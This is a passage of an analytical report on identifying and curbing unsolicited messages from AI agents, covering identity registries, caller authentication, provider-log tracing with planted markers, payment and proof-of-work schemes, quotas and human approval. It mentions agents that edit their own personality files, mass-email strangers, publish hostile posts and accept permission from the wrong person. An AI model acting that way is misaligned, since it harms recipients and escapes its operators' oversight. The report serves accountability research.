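Lin and colleagues propose a fuller system, Binding Agent ID. The agent's configuration includes the owner's biometric details, which the agent uses to check the identity of anyone who tries to operate it. The owner also registers on a blockchain, a shared public ledger that is very hard to alter. An approved institution confirms that the owner is a real person, and the owner can then prove this without revealing a name. The agent has its own ledger entry, which links to the owner's and lists the agent's abilities and contact details.

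The system also checks the agent's code. The agent's identifier is a fingerprint of its program, so changing the program changes the fingerprint. When the agent deals with somebody, it supplies a mathematical proof that it is running the registered program, along with a credential showing what its owner has allowed it to do. The other party can check the proof without seeing the code. Lin and colleagues built a prototype and report that checking takes milliseconds.

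The main example in Binding Agent ID is an agent that buys a laptop from a merchant's agent. The system suits that case well, because each side wants to know whom it is paying or supplying and can refuse to deal with an unregistered agent. Someone who gets an unsolicited email has not chosen to deal with the agent that sent it, so the system would help them only if their mailbox provider required a proof before delivering the message.

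Binding Agent ID is also poorly suited to unattended agents. Its biometric check can show that the owner started an agent, but the owner isn't there to be checked when the agent later writes to a stranger. Its code check is hard to apply to an agent like Rathbun, which could edit the file that set its personality. If the fingerprint covered that file, every edit would require a new registration, and if it didn't, the fingerprint would be little help in predicting the agent's behavior. The code check also wouldn't cover a language model running on another company's servers.

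The public ledger shows only that a verified person exists. The institution that checked the owner's identity would normally have the owner's name, so a recipient who wanted it would need the institution's cooperation or a court order. That is a reasonable protection for owners, but it makes the institution's disclosure rules as important as the cryptography.

### China's scheme

China has built a national scheme in which two government agencies each hold half of the link between an agent and its owner. This account comes from He and colleagues, some of whom work for the organisations behind the scheme, and they acknowledge that this raises doubts about their independence.

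An owner first proves their identity, including through a facial check, using an online service run by the Ministry of Public Security. The ministry then sends the State Information Center, which keeps the register of agents, only a reference number and confirmation that the person is real, not the owner's name. The center always receives the same number for that person, but the ministry gives every other organisation a different one, so organisations can't use the numbers to match their records. Companies go through a separate check against the national register of organisations.

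The owner then installs connecting software on the machine where the agent runs. The agent creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps the private one and registers the public one with the center. It then gets a credential confirming that it has a verified owner. The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which also runs the country's .cn domains, gives the agent an address that looks like an email address.

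When the agent uses a website or other service that requires accountability, it generates a fresh proof from its credential. The service checks and stores the proof. The stored proof lets the service show which agent made the request, but doesn't reveal the owner.

| Party | What it holds | What it does not receive |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | The reference number and the owner's identity | Any information about the owner's agents |
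| State Information Center | The reference number and the agents linked to it | The owner's identity |
| CNNIC | Each agent's address and public key | The reference number or the owner's identity |
| Service the agent uses | The agent's identifier and a record of its requests | The reference number or the owner's identity |

To trace an agent, a legal authority orders the State Information Center to hand over the agent's reference number, then orders the ministry to reveal whose number it is. Only the legal authority ever has both pieces of information. This is an advantage over a single database, because someone who hacked or bribed only one of the agencies would get names or agents but couldn't match them.

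If Rathbun had registered under such a scheme and GitHub had demanded a proof with each request, GitHub would have had good evidence that Rathbun's agent submitted the code. Shambaugh still would have had to persuade an authority to trace the owner, because the scheme gives victims no way to identify anyone themselves. He et al. defend this restriction as necessary to protect owners from platforms and other businesses. Relying on an authority might be acceptable after a false accusation, but no authority will trace the sender of a $20 sales pitch.

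The power to revoke credentials could be more useful against nuisance. Because all of a person's agents share one reference number, the center can cut them all off at once without learning whose they are. Services would then reject the agents' next requests. A thousand agents would therefore count as one, which few email limits achieve. But only authorized government agencies can request revocation, and according to He and colleagues, it is still unsettled which agencies qualify and how an owner could appeal.

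The scheme also has a gap for email. It covers requests that carry a proof and messages that the agent signs. Only ordinary evidence can tie an agent to anything else it does. That would include an email to a stranger, unless the agent signed it or a mailbox provider asked for a proof. Registration is voluntary under present law, so an operator can also stay out and avoid services that require it.

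### The privacy objection and the uncertain launch

He et al. openly acknowledge their system's weaknesses. Law and administration, not mathematics, keep the two agencies separate, and both belong to the same state. An authority that can compel both can identify anyone, and no technical control blocks an improper request. The agencies keep separate logs, and no single body can combine them to audit a trace from start to finish. The system doesn't tell owners when somebody has identified them.

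The scheme may also identify the wrong person. Somebody could pay another person to pass the identity check, or trick them into it, then use that person's registration for an unlimited number of agents. Other real-name systems have produced black markets in verified accounts, and He and colleagues expect the same here. Even a trace that worked as designed would then lead to someone who had no part in what the agent did.

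Together, these concessions amount to a serious privacy objection. He and colleagues state it themselves, as the charge that the scheme provides "state legibility of the agent economy with privacy as its business-facing surface". They reply that registration is voluntary, that businesses never see an identity and that neither agency can identify an owner on its own. They conclude that the design is defensible only where the tracing authority is credibly constrained, and they decline to judge whether China meets that condition.

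That leaves the objection largely unanswered. The scheme protects someone who runs a shopping agent and doesn't want every shop to know their name, but not someone whose agent publishes criticism of the government. He and colleagues accept that another design would resist abuse better, by making identification mathematically impossible unless several parties cooperated. They argue that it would be harder to run nationally, and that a state would probably appoint all those parties anyway. The second argument is weaker in countries where courts, regulators and private bodies are more independent of one another.

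He and colleagues wrote before the scheme opened to the public, which they said would happen in the third quarter of 2026. It is unclear whether it did, as no announcement of a launch seems to have become public by early December. They had promised to report, where the government allowed it, how many agents were registered and how often authorities had traced one. They also promised not to treat a low number of traces as proof that the scheme worked, since it could equally mean few people were using it.

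Other Chinese projects with similar names have moved ahead and are easy to mistake for this launch. In June, Cao (2026), in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*, reported on a national framework for connecting agents, intended to cut costs and improve security. In July, 王 and 夏 (2026), in *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布*, reported for the state broadcaster CCTV that organisers had issued more than 2,000 identity codes for agents in key industries. These codes come from a set of seven guidance standards. In October, the financial newspaper 证券时报 reported in *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入* that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology had begun trial operation of its own identity network and opened it to outside applicants.

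None of these reports mentions the division of knowledge between the ministry and the State Information Center. They do show that Chinese institutions are investing in agent registration. So does a policy document that, according to the Chinese technology policy site Geopolitechs, discusses registration platforms and digital identities for agents. But a Chinese registration would not help a journalist in London identify an operator in Ohio. No agreements exist for recognising agent identities across borders, according to He and colleagues, who predict that countries with strong legal protections will refuse tracing requests from countries without them.

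### Caller authentication and business text registration

American phone companies have tried something similar on a large scale. Since June 2021 the FCC has required large carriers to use STIR/SHAKEN on the internet-based parts of their networks. The caller's carrier adds a digital signature to the call, and the recipient's carrier checks it, much as mail servers check a domain's signature on an email.

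The signature carries one of three grades. An A means that the carrier knows its customer and has confirmed that the customer may use the displayed number. A B means that the carrier knows the customer but not whether they may use the number. A C means only that the carrier knows where the call entered its network. Investigators know which carrier signed the call and can ask it to identify the customer, though the person answering doesn't learn the caller's name.

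The volume of automated calls has barely changed. YouMail, which makes call-blocking software, estimated that Americans received 50.5 billion robocalls in 2021 and 52.8 billion in 2024. These totals include calls that people want, such as appointment reminders. But robocall complaints to the FTC fell by about two-thirds, from more than 3.4 million in the year to September 2021 to 1.1 million in the year to September 2024. Caller authentication probably explains some of the drop, but blocking apps also improved over the same period, regulators pursued the carriers that let illegal calls in, and some people may have stopped complaining.

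The effect is modest partly because older parts of the phone network can't carry the signatures. TransNexus, which sells call-authentication software, found that only about two in five calls in 2024 still had a signature when they arrived. A signature's reliability also depends on the carrier that signs the call. Lingo Telecom gave the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire an A rating, even though they displayed someone else's number.

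Action against carriers has produced a much clearer result. In 2021 a group led by Roy Cox Jr. and Michael Aaron Jones, both already banned from telemarketing, made more than five billion calls in three months, many about car warranties. In July 2022 the FCC named eight companies that had carried the group's calls and ordered other carriers to stop accepting the traffic. It later reported that warranty calls had fallen by 99%. The $300 million fine came a year later, so it can't explain the drop. The calls fell because investigators could trace them from carrier to carrier and then shut off the route.

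Registration of business text messages goes further, because it requires a name. Since 2023, the main American mobile networks and their suppliers have blocked business texts from ordinary ten-digit numbers unless the business has registered. The business must give its legal name and usually a tax number, describe what it will send, provide sample messages and explain how recipients agreed to get them. T-Mobile's daily limit covers the whole business, so a business can't send more by buying more numbers. An equivalent rule for email would count an operator's thousand agents as one sender.

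Criminals have found ways around business registration, such as sending texts from consumer SIM cards or through iMessage and similar services. Americans reported losing $470 million in 2024 to scams that began with a text, more than five times the 2020 figure, although the number of reports had fallen. Losses don't measure how many unwanted texts people received, and nobody knows how many there would have been without registration. Still, the figures give reason to doubt that a register of agents would stop fraud. A register would be more useful for identifying businesses that send too many messages but want to keep sending legally.

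### Proof of delegation in email

Kgomo proposes bringing some of this to email through "SMTP stamps", named after the protocol that carries mail between servers. He argues that an agent's right to contact a stranger should depend on a verifiable account of the authority somebody has delegated to it. The email would disclose that an agent is writing, whose authority it is using and what that authority allows. It would also tell the recipient how to reach someone who can stop the agent or answer for it.

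Christopher's email had an AI label and its host's domain, but these met only part of this standard. To meet the rest, the email would have had to identify the operator, or at least someone acting for the operator, and show that the operator had authorised Christopher to sell research to strangers.

A host could provide a simple version with existing technology. It would check each operator's identity once, then add a statement to the header of every email the operator's agents send. The statement might give the operator's account number, the kind of message the operator has approved and an address for complaints. The host's DKIM signature could cover the statement, so any change made in transit would be detectable. The recipient would rely on the host to have checked properly, as with an A grade on a phone call.

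This would give Kgomo someone to contact, but it would not reduce the number of emails. A professor could get forty in a week, each with valid proof that a different person had authorised it. The stamp's usefulness also depends on how mailbox providers treat mail without one. If they deliver it as usual, operators with something to hide will leave the stamp off. Providers can't reject all unstamped mail, because they can't reliably tell which of it came from agents, and ordinary people would lose their messages. A provider could instead trust stamped mail from a good host slightly more than similar unstamped mail. Operators would then have a reason to use the stamp, and a host that vouched carelessly would lose the benefit for all its customers, as careless phone carriers have lost access to other networks.

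### Tracing an agent through its model provider

Registration can't identify an operator who never registered. Chocron and colleagues propose finding such operators through the logs of the company whose model the agent calls. They suggest adding something distinctive to text the agent will read, then asking the company which account sent that text to the model, because the logs alone don't show which session produced a particular email.

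Suppose a professor complains about an agent on a private server that keeps writing to her. An authorised body with an established relationship with the model's provider, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, helps her send a reply containing an unusual reference code and records when the agent is likely to have read it. The agent's software passes her reply to the model, so the code ends up in the provider's logs. The authorised body must then ask the provider to search for the code, because the professor can't make that request herself.

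The authorised body then sends the code and a narrow time window to each provider that might be involved. Each provider searches for the code in its sessions that were active in that window. If it finds the code, it can warn or suspend the customer, or keep the evidence and disclose the customer's details once it gets a valid legal order. The authorised body doesn't see unrelated conversations, and the operator doesn't need to have registered or agreed to anything.

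In testing, the search recovered every reference code that Chocron and colleagues put into a conversation. A random code is also extremely unlikely to appear in someone else's session by chance. But some agents summarise a message or turn speech into text before passing it to the model, and the code can be lost in that step.

Chocron and colleagues therefore also tested signals made up of several ordinary features of a message, such as its subject, tone or writing habits. Many people write angrily or mention their travel plans, so one feature is not enough to identify someone, but a particular combination of features within a few minutes is much rarer. The provider uses a classifier, a program trained to recognise the features, and counts how many of the chosen ones appear in each session.

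To test this, they generated 200,000 conversations with a language model, each twelve messages long and about everyday subjects. They defined 30 features of writing style. To mark a conversation, they chose some of these features at random and had a model rewrite the human side to include them. With five features added and at least three required for a match, the search found 96.4% of the marked conversations and wrongly matched 1.5% of about 180,000 unmarked ones.

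Even that low error rate produces many false matches when the provider has to search many sessions. If 10,000 are active in the time window and one belongs to the agent, the search will return about 150 innocent sessions along with the right one. A stricter setting, with nine features planted and six required, found 79.0% of marked conversations and wrongly matched 0.20% of the others. In the same window, it would return about 20 innocent sessions but miss the agent about one time in five.

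| Setting | Agent found | Innocent sessions among 10,000 | Chance that a given match is the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five features | 96.4% | About 150 | About 1 in 157 |
| Six of nine features | 79.0% | About 20 | About 1 in 26 |

Odds like these don't justify suspending a customer. A busy provider could have a million sessions in the window, and even the stricter setting would then produce about 2,000 false matches. Chocron and colleagues present the results as a ranked list for investigators to review, not as proof. They also want providers to limit and record requests, and to choose a setting based on how much harm a false match could do.

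Repeating the exercise would help a great deal. If the professor sent a second set of messages with different features, and the errors in the two rounds were unrelated, only about two of the 150 innocent sessions would match both times. The agent would match both times in about 93% of cases. The errors would probably be partly related, though, because a long and varied conversation is more likely to contain any given feature. The professor would also have to keep corresponding with an agent she wanted to stop hearing from.

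The test used only artificial conversations, and real email threads with strangers are often much shorter than twelve messages. Detection rates also fall when operators know about the scheme and try to defeat it. The method is therefore most promising for careless operators, for whom a simple reference code will often be enough.

This method would add little in the iLands cases. If PawLogic pays for the model, the search would lead to PawLogic, which recipients could already identify from the email's domain. PawLogic would still have to say which user was responsible. The method could have been far more useful in the Rathbun and Tenner cases, where there was no agent host to ask. Tenner described itself as an instance of Claude, so Anthropic may well have had an account for whoever was paying. Rathbun's operator used several providers, but a match at any one of them could have provided a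 lead if the search took place before the operator deleted the agent and the provider deleted its logs.

Even a correct match identifies an account, not necessarily a person. The customer might have signed up with a false name or had their access key stolen, so investigators would still need payment records or other evidence. Providers also have to agree to take part, and searching customers' conversations over an unwanted sales pitch would be hard to justify. The method makes more sense for harassment, fraud or an attack on somebody's reputation.

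Tracing an agent through a provider's logs doesn't work when the model runs on the operator's own hardware, because no provider has a log of what the model read. Chocron and colleagues exclude such agents, and argue that most operators will prefer hosted models because they are more capable and less trouble. Capability has become a weaker reason to prefer them. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that the best downloadable models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones, and that the gap had shrunk over time.

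The largest downloadable models need expensive servers, so many people rent access to them from hosting companies, whose logs investigators could still ask to search. But a much smaller model, running on a computer in the operator's home, can write an email offering strangers a $20 fact-check.

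## Charges, quotas and human approval

An agent that nobody can trace still has to deliver its messages. Mailbox providers, agent hosts and recipients can limit those messages without knowing who runs the agent or deciding who is at fault. They can charge for each message, cap how many anyone sends or receives, or hold messages until a person approves them.

### When an unsolicited offer pays

Razzlo, the iLands agent that wrote to DB Pro's founder, offered competitor research for $20, according to Kgomo. Sending an offer like this is worthwhile if the chance of a sale times the profit per sale exceeds the cost of the message. If each message costs 2 cents (an illustrative figure) and the whole $20 is profit, the operator breaks even with one sale per 1,000 messages. A charge of 50 cents per message would raise the cost to 52 cents and the break-even rate to 26 sales per 1,000.

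The operator doesn't pay for the recipients' time. If a recipient's time is worth $30 an hour, a minute spent on the offer is worth 50 cents, so the 50-cent charge would roughly cover that minute. Tailoring can increase the time a message takes. Kgomo can dismiss an irrelevant pitch after half a sentence, but he needs longer to evaluate a plausible criticism of his own product.

Charges have less effect on operators who aren't seeking a profit, such as the operator of MJ Rathbun. A host could also pay the charge itself, as PawLogic did with much of the cost of running its agents.

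Older spam depended on email being almost free to send. In 2008 researchers infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers, and changed the links in some of its spam so they led to harmless copies of the advertised sites. Over 26 days, the computers they observed tried to send about 348 million emails for an online pharmacy. Receiving servers accepted roughly a quarter of them, and 28 people tried to buy something, or one for every 12.4 million attempted emails. The orders would have brought in about $2,700. A charge of a thousandth of a cent per attempted email would have added up to more than that.

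At Storm's response rate, an agent that spent 2 cents on each email would spend about $250,000 to make one sale, so it would have to choose its recipients better. But a charge just large enough to make Storm's campaign unprofitable would add almost nothing to the agent's costs.

### The banks behind spam

Spam also stops being profitable if the seller can't collect the money. For a 2011 study, researchers bought goods advertised in spam and traced the payments. Only 13 banks handled the 76 purchases they could trace, and three of those banks served the sellers behind more than 95% of the spam in the analysis. A seller could replace a blocked domain for as little as a dollar, but arranging a new bank account for card payments took days or weeks.

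Agents that take card payments depend on banks and payment companies too. If agents sell through their host, a payment company can pressure the host, which could lose all its agents' card sales at once. An agent can avoid banks by accepting only cryptocurrency, but few people would set up a wallet to buy a $20 memo. Cutting off payments also doesn't stop an agent from sending a thank-you email or publishing a hostile blog post, since neither involves a sale.

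### Paying with computation

In 1992 Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that a sender's computer do some work for each email, as an alternative to charging money. Hashcash, which Adam Back invented independently, is the best-known version. The sender's computer combines the recipient's address, the date and a number, and computes a hash of the result. It keeps changing the number until the hash starts with enough zeros. Finding a hash that starts with 20 binary zeros takes about a million attempts on average (2<sup>20</sup>), but the recipient's server can check the result by computing one hash. The sender's computer must repeat the search for every recipient, and the server can reject a result that it has seen before.

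Stamps require no bank, account or name. A thousand agents that send one message each have to do the same total work as one agent that sends a thousand, so an operator gains nothing by spreading messages across more agents.

Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzle would need to be. They estimated that a spammer's computer cost about $1 a day to run and that the spammer would want to make $1 a day in profit from it. If advertisers paid a tenth of a cent per email, the puzzle would have to limit each computer to 2,000 emails a day, so it would have to take 43 seconds per email. Spammers could also hijack other people's computers and pay nothing. If they controlled a million computers, keeping spam down to 1% of legitimate email would require a limit of 250 emails a day per computer, or nearly six minutes per email.

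Laurie and Clayton then checked these limits against the records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider and found that a puzzle hard enough to stop spammers would also have stopped many legitimate senders. Depending on the estimate, between 0.6% and 1.6% of customers already sent more email in a day than the puzzle would allow. Between 5% and 13% would have had trouble during the hours when they used email, because many people turn on their computers just before writing, while spammers' computers can solve puzzles all night.

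The main replies applied the puzzle selectively. Adam Back wrote in 2004 that he was using Hashcash to keep filters from mistaking good mail for spam, and wasn't requiring it from everyone. *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange* (Gardner-Stephen) proposed requiring the work only for mail that already looked like spam. *Proof of Work can Work* (Liu and Camp, 2006) suggested setting the difficulty according to the sender's reputation. CircleID explains that a computer sending mail for the first time had at least a 95% chance of sending spam, so newcomers would get the hardest puzzles. Setting difficulty by reputation answers much of the objection about hijacked computers, but it also penalises every honest newcomer and relies on a reputation system that can block bad senders by itself.

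Stamps are even less suitable for agents. A six-minute wait is annoying for a person, but an agent can do something else in the meantime. If a rented processor costs 5 cents an hour, each stamp costs about half a cent. That raises the break-even rate on a $20 offer only from 10 to about 12 sales per 10,000 messages.

### Deposits that recipients can keep

A refundable deposit can cost unwelcome senders more than welcome ones. Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash (2006), in *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication*, call their version an "attention bond". The recipient sets the deposit required for a stranger's first message, and messages without it don't get through. After reading the message, the recipient decides whether to keep the money. Known correspondents don't need a deposit.

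If the deposit is 50 cents and nine out of ten recipients keep it, an agent loses 45 cents per message on average. A student whose questions annoy only one recipient in ten loses 5 cents. With a flat charge, each would pay 50 cents per message.

Loder and colleagues show that deposits can work better than a perfect spam filter. A message might be worth $2 to the sender and cost the recipient 30 cents in wasted time. A perfect filter would block it because the recipient doesn't want it. If the recipient instead reads it and keeps the sender's 50-cent deposit, the recipient gains 20 cents and the sender gains $1.50, ignoring the small cost of sending.

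However, recipients have a reason to charge too much. In the simplest version of the model, messages vary evenly in value and the recipient always keeps the deposit. The most profitable deposit for the recipient is then

*b* = ½(*s* − *c* + *h*)

where *s* is the most that any message is worth to its sender, *c* is the cost of sending and *h* is the average net cost to the recipient of reading a message. The best deposit for sender and recipient together is simply *h*. If *s* is $2, *c* is 2 cents and *h* is 50 cents, the recipient would ask for $1.24, more than twice the best amount. Some messages that would do more good than harm would then go unsent. Giving forfeited deposits to charity would remove the temptation to overcharge.

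Recipients may return deposits to show interest, to build a reputation that attracts good senders, or because they expect to write back and forth. These reasons matter less to a professor who doesn't expect to hear from the agent again.

John Levine, who later co-wrote the 2026 DMARC standard, raised practical objections in *Attention Bonds* (2008), a post on his blog, Internet and e-mail policy and practice. He predicted that swindlers would trick people into writing to them and keep the deposits. Agents would be particularly easy to trick, because anyone could put up a thousand web pages by imaginary people who want to buy research. Levine also pointed out that a two-dollar deposit would be a lot of money for a student in a poor country, who might not have a bank account to pay it from. He estimated that even if only one email in a hundred carried a deposit, the system would have to handle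 about a thousand times as many transactions as PayPal did then.

LinkedIn already uses something like a deposit. Paying members get a monthly allowance of messages to people outside their network, and LinkedIn restores a message to the allowance if the recipient responds within 90 days. But a refusal counts as a response, so the refund rewards any message that gets an answer.

### Agents that can pay

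Paying small sums automatically has become much easier since Levine wrote. When an agent's software requests a paid resource from a website, the site can reply with a price using x402, an open payment standard. The software then signs a payment from the agent's cryptocurrency wallet and repeats the request. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in July that a new foundation with 40 members would look after the standard, which came from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase.

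Some email services for agents already accept these payments. AgentMail's *x402* guide lists a new mailbox at $2. x402mail charges half a cent per email and has no other limit on volume, because "payment is the rate limit". If its AI filter classifies a message as spam, the service does not send it but keeps the payment. After five such messages, the service blocks the wallet for 30 minutes, but it never bans a wallet permanently.

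At half a cent each, 27,000 emails would cost $135. The charge has about the same effect on the break-even rate as the six-minute puzzle. The money goes to the email service, not to the recipients. AgentMail's fee makes it more expensive to keep abandoning mailboxes, but an operator who sends 1,000 emails from a $2 mailbox pays only a fifth of a cent for each.

Other schemes pay the recipient. Heed, a messaging system that launched on two cryptocurrency networks, passes the whole fee to the recipient, who sets the amount. Hunted.space's *VipInbox x402* page describes a paid inbox whose owner keeps 85%. In *Talking to Agents* (2026), a developer describes charging agents $1 to leave a message. That charge would raise the break-even rate on a $20 offer to 51 sales per 1,000 messages. There is little sign of demand so far. VipInbox's x402 launch got three votes on the site Product Hunt. The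 payments the developer lists were for only 10 cents, and two of them came from an agent with "test" in its name.

An agent that can find someone's ordinary email address has no reason to pay to use a special one. The fee would matter only if recipients refused free mail from strangers, including students and customers who have no wallet. Recipients could charge only agents, but operators could then avoid the fee by leaving off the AI label.

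Payment doesn't identify the operator either. Heed verifies which wallet sent a message, but not the name and website the sender typed in. Someone could therefore pay the fee and harass a recipient anonymously.

Even deposits work well only if unwanted senders won't match them. *The Inbox as a Coordination Primitive for LLM Agent Societies* (Sreedhar, Chari and colleagues, 2026) simulated groups of up to 16,000 agents. Each requester had to find ten of the 24 agents that shared its interest, while spam filled everyone's inboxes. Recipients who read mail in order of arrival read none of the genuine requests, because the researchers had deliberately sent enough spam to crowd them out. When recipients read messages with deposits first, a requester with a good directory found about 60% of the right agents, whatever the size of the group. But only genuine requesters paid deposits in that test.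 In another test, spammers who paid the same deposit removed the advantage, and spammers who paid double kept genuine requests from being read at all.

### Quotas for agents, operators and recipients

A quota limits messages without charging for them, so a rich operator can't pay to exceed it. Its effect depends on whether it counts messages per agent or across the whole fleet. If 27,000 agents in a fleet each write to one new person a day, and one message in 5,000 goes to the same professor, that professor gets about 38 messages a week.

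| Who has the quota | Example | What the professor could still receive | How to get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent | One new person a day | A first message from every agent | Start more agents |
| Each operator | Ten new people a day | A first message from every operator | Open accounts under other names |
| Each recipient | One new sender a week | One first message a week | Use a route that the quota doesn't cover |

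Halving each agent's quota would halve the professor's mail, but doubling the size of the fleet would bring it back to the original volume. A quota for each operator treats a fleet as one sender, but only if the host knows which agents belong to the same operator. A quota for each recipient works without identifying the operators, and the professor's limit stays the same however many operators there are.

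If 50 hosts each allowed one approach a week, though, the professor could still get 50 a week. A mailbox provider can limit the total because it receives its users' mail from every host, although a professor with addresses at two providers would still have two quotas. Since 2024, WhatsApp has similarly limited how many marketing messages a person gets from all businesses combined. Its owner, Meta, can enforce this because every message passes through its service.

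Quotas should count first messages to strangers instead of all mail. At the British provider Laurie and Clayton studied, 6.5% of senders sent at least 60 emails a day, and many of those emails were probably replies or messages to people the senders knew. A limit on new recipients would not restrict that correspondence.

A recipient's quota needs a better rule than first come, first served, because a spammer could use up the professor's allowance every Monday morning. In another of Sreedhar and colleagues' tests, an agent could read only four of 32 waiting messages. A language model that chose from one-line descriptions found the relevant message 77% of the time, while every other method, including reading messages with deposits first, found it less than half the time. The model used nearly five times as many tokens as reading only the relevant message would have. When the agent could read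 16 messages, reading those with deposits first always found the relevant one and used about a quarter as many tokens as the model.

### The cost of human approval

Requiring approval slows agents to the speed at which people can read. If a fleet sends 27,000 emails a day and each takes 30 seconds to review, the reviews take 225 hours, or about 28 eight-hour shifts. At $20 an hour, they cost $4,500 a day, or about 17 cents per email. Approval would raise the break-even rate on a $20 offer to about 9 sales per 1,000 emails, a much bigger increase than x402mail's fee would cause.

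An operator with one agent would spend only 30 seconds a day on approvals, while an operator with a thousand would spend more than eight hours. The requirement would therefore mainly burden people who run fleets of agents, but it wouldn't stop forty careful operators from each approving an email to the same professor.

Reviewers could save time by approving each new recipient or each campaign instead of every message. The figures below assume three messages per recipient, 1,000 recipients per campaign and ten minutes to review each campaign.

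| What a person approves | Approvals a day | Time needed | What the person doesn't check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each message | 27,000 | 225 hours | Nothing, if they read every message |
| Each new recipient, with the first message | 9,000 | 75 hours | Later messages |
| Each campaign | 9 | 1.5 hours | Individual recipients and most of the wording |

Somebody asked to approve thank-you notes to admired programmers might well have agreed. They would have been more likely to spot the problem if they had seen a draft to Rob Pike and learned that the agent had extracted his address from a code change. For unsolicited email, the best compromise is probably to have a person approve each new recipient. That person would decide whether the agent may intrude on a stranger, and the agent could then answer replies on its own. Agents that argue or negotiate would need closer supervision.

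These figures hold only if people read what they approve. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of its requests for permission. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Evidence from medicine points more clearly to fatigue. In 2017 Jessica Ancker and colleagues reported that primary care clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a computer's reminder with each additional reminder they got during a patient's visit.

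Reviewers also miss problems more often when problems are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when 1% of the images did. If email reviewers also missed 30% of problems and 1% of the 27,000 drafts were unacceptable, about 80 unacceptable emails would go out each day.

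A host could measure this by adding test drafts that should be rejected to the queue, as airports add images of weapons to luggage scans. If a reviewer approved too many of them, the host could lower the number of messages that person could approve each day.

The host's mail server should enforce human approval, because an agent may accept permission from the wrong person, as the agent Ash did from Natalie in *Agents of Chaos*. The server can hold each draft until the account holder approves it, and record who did so and when. If a recipient later sued over the message, the operator could not deny having had a chance to stop it.
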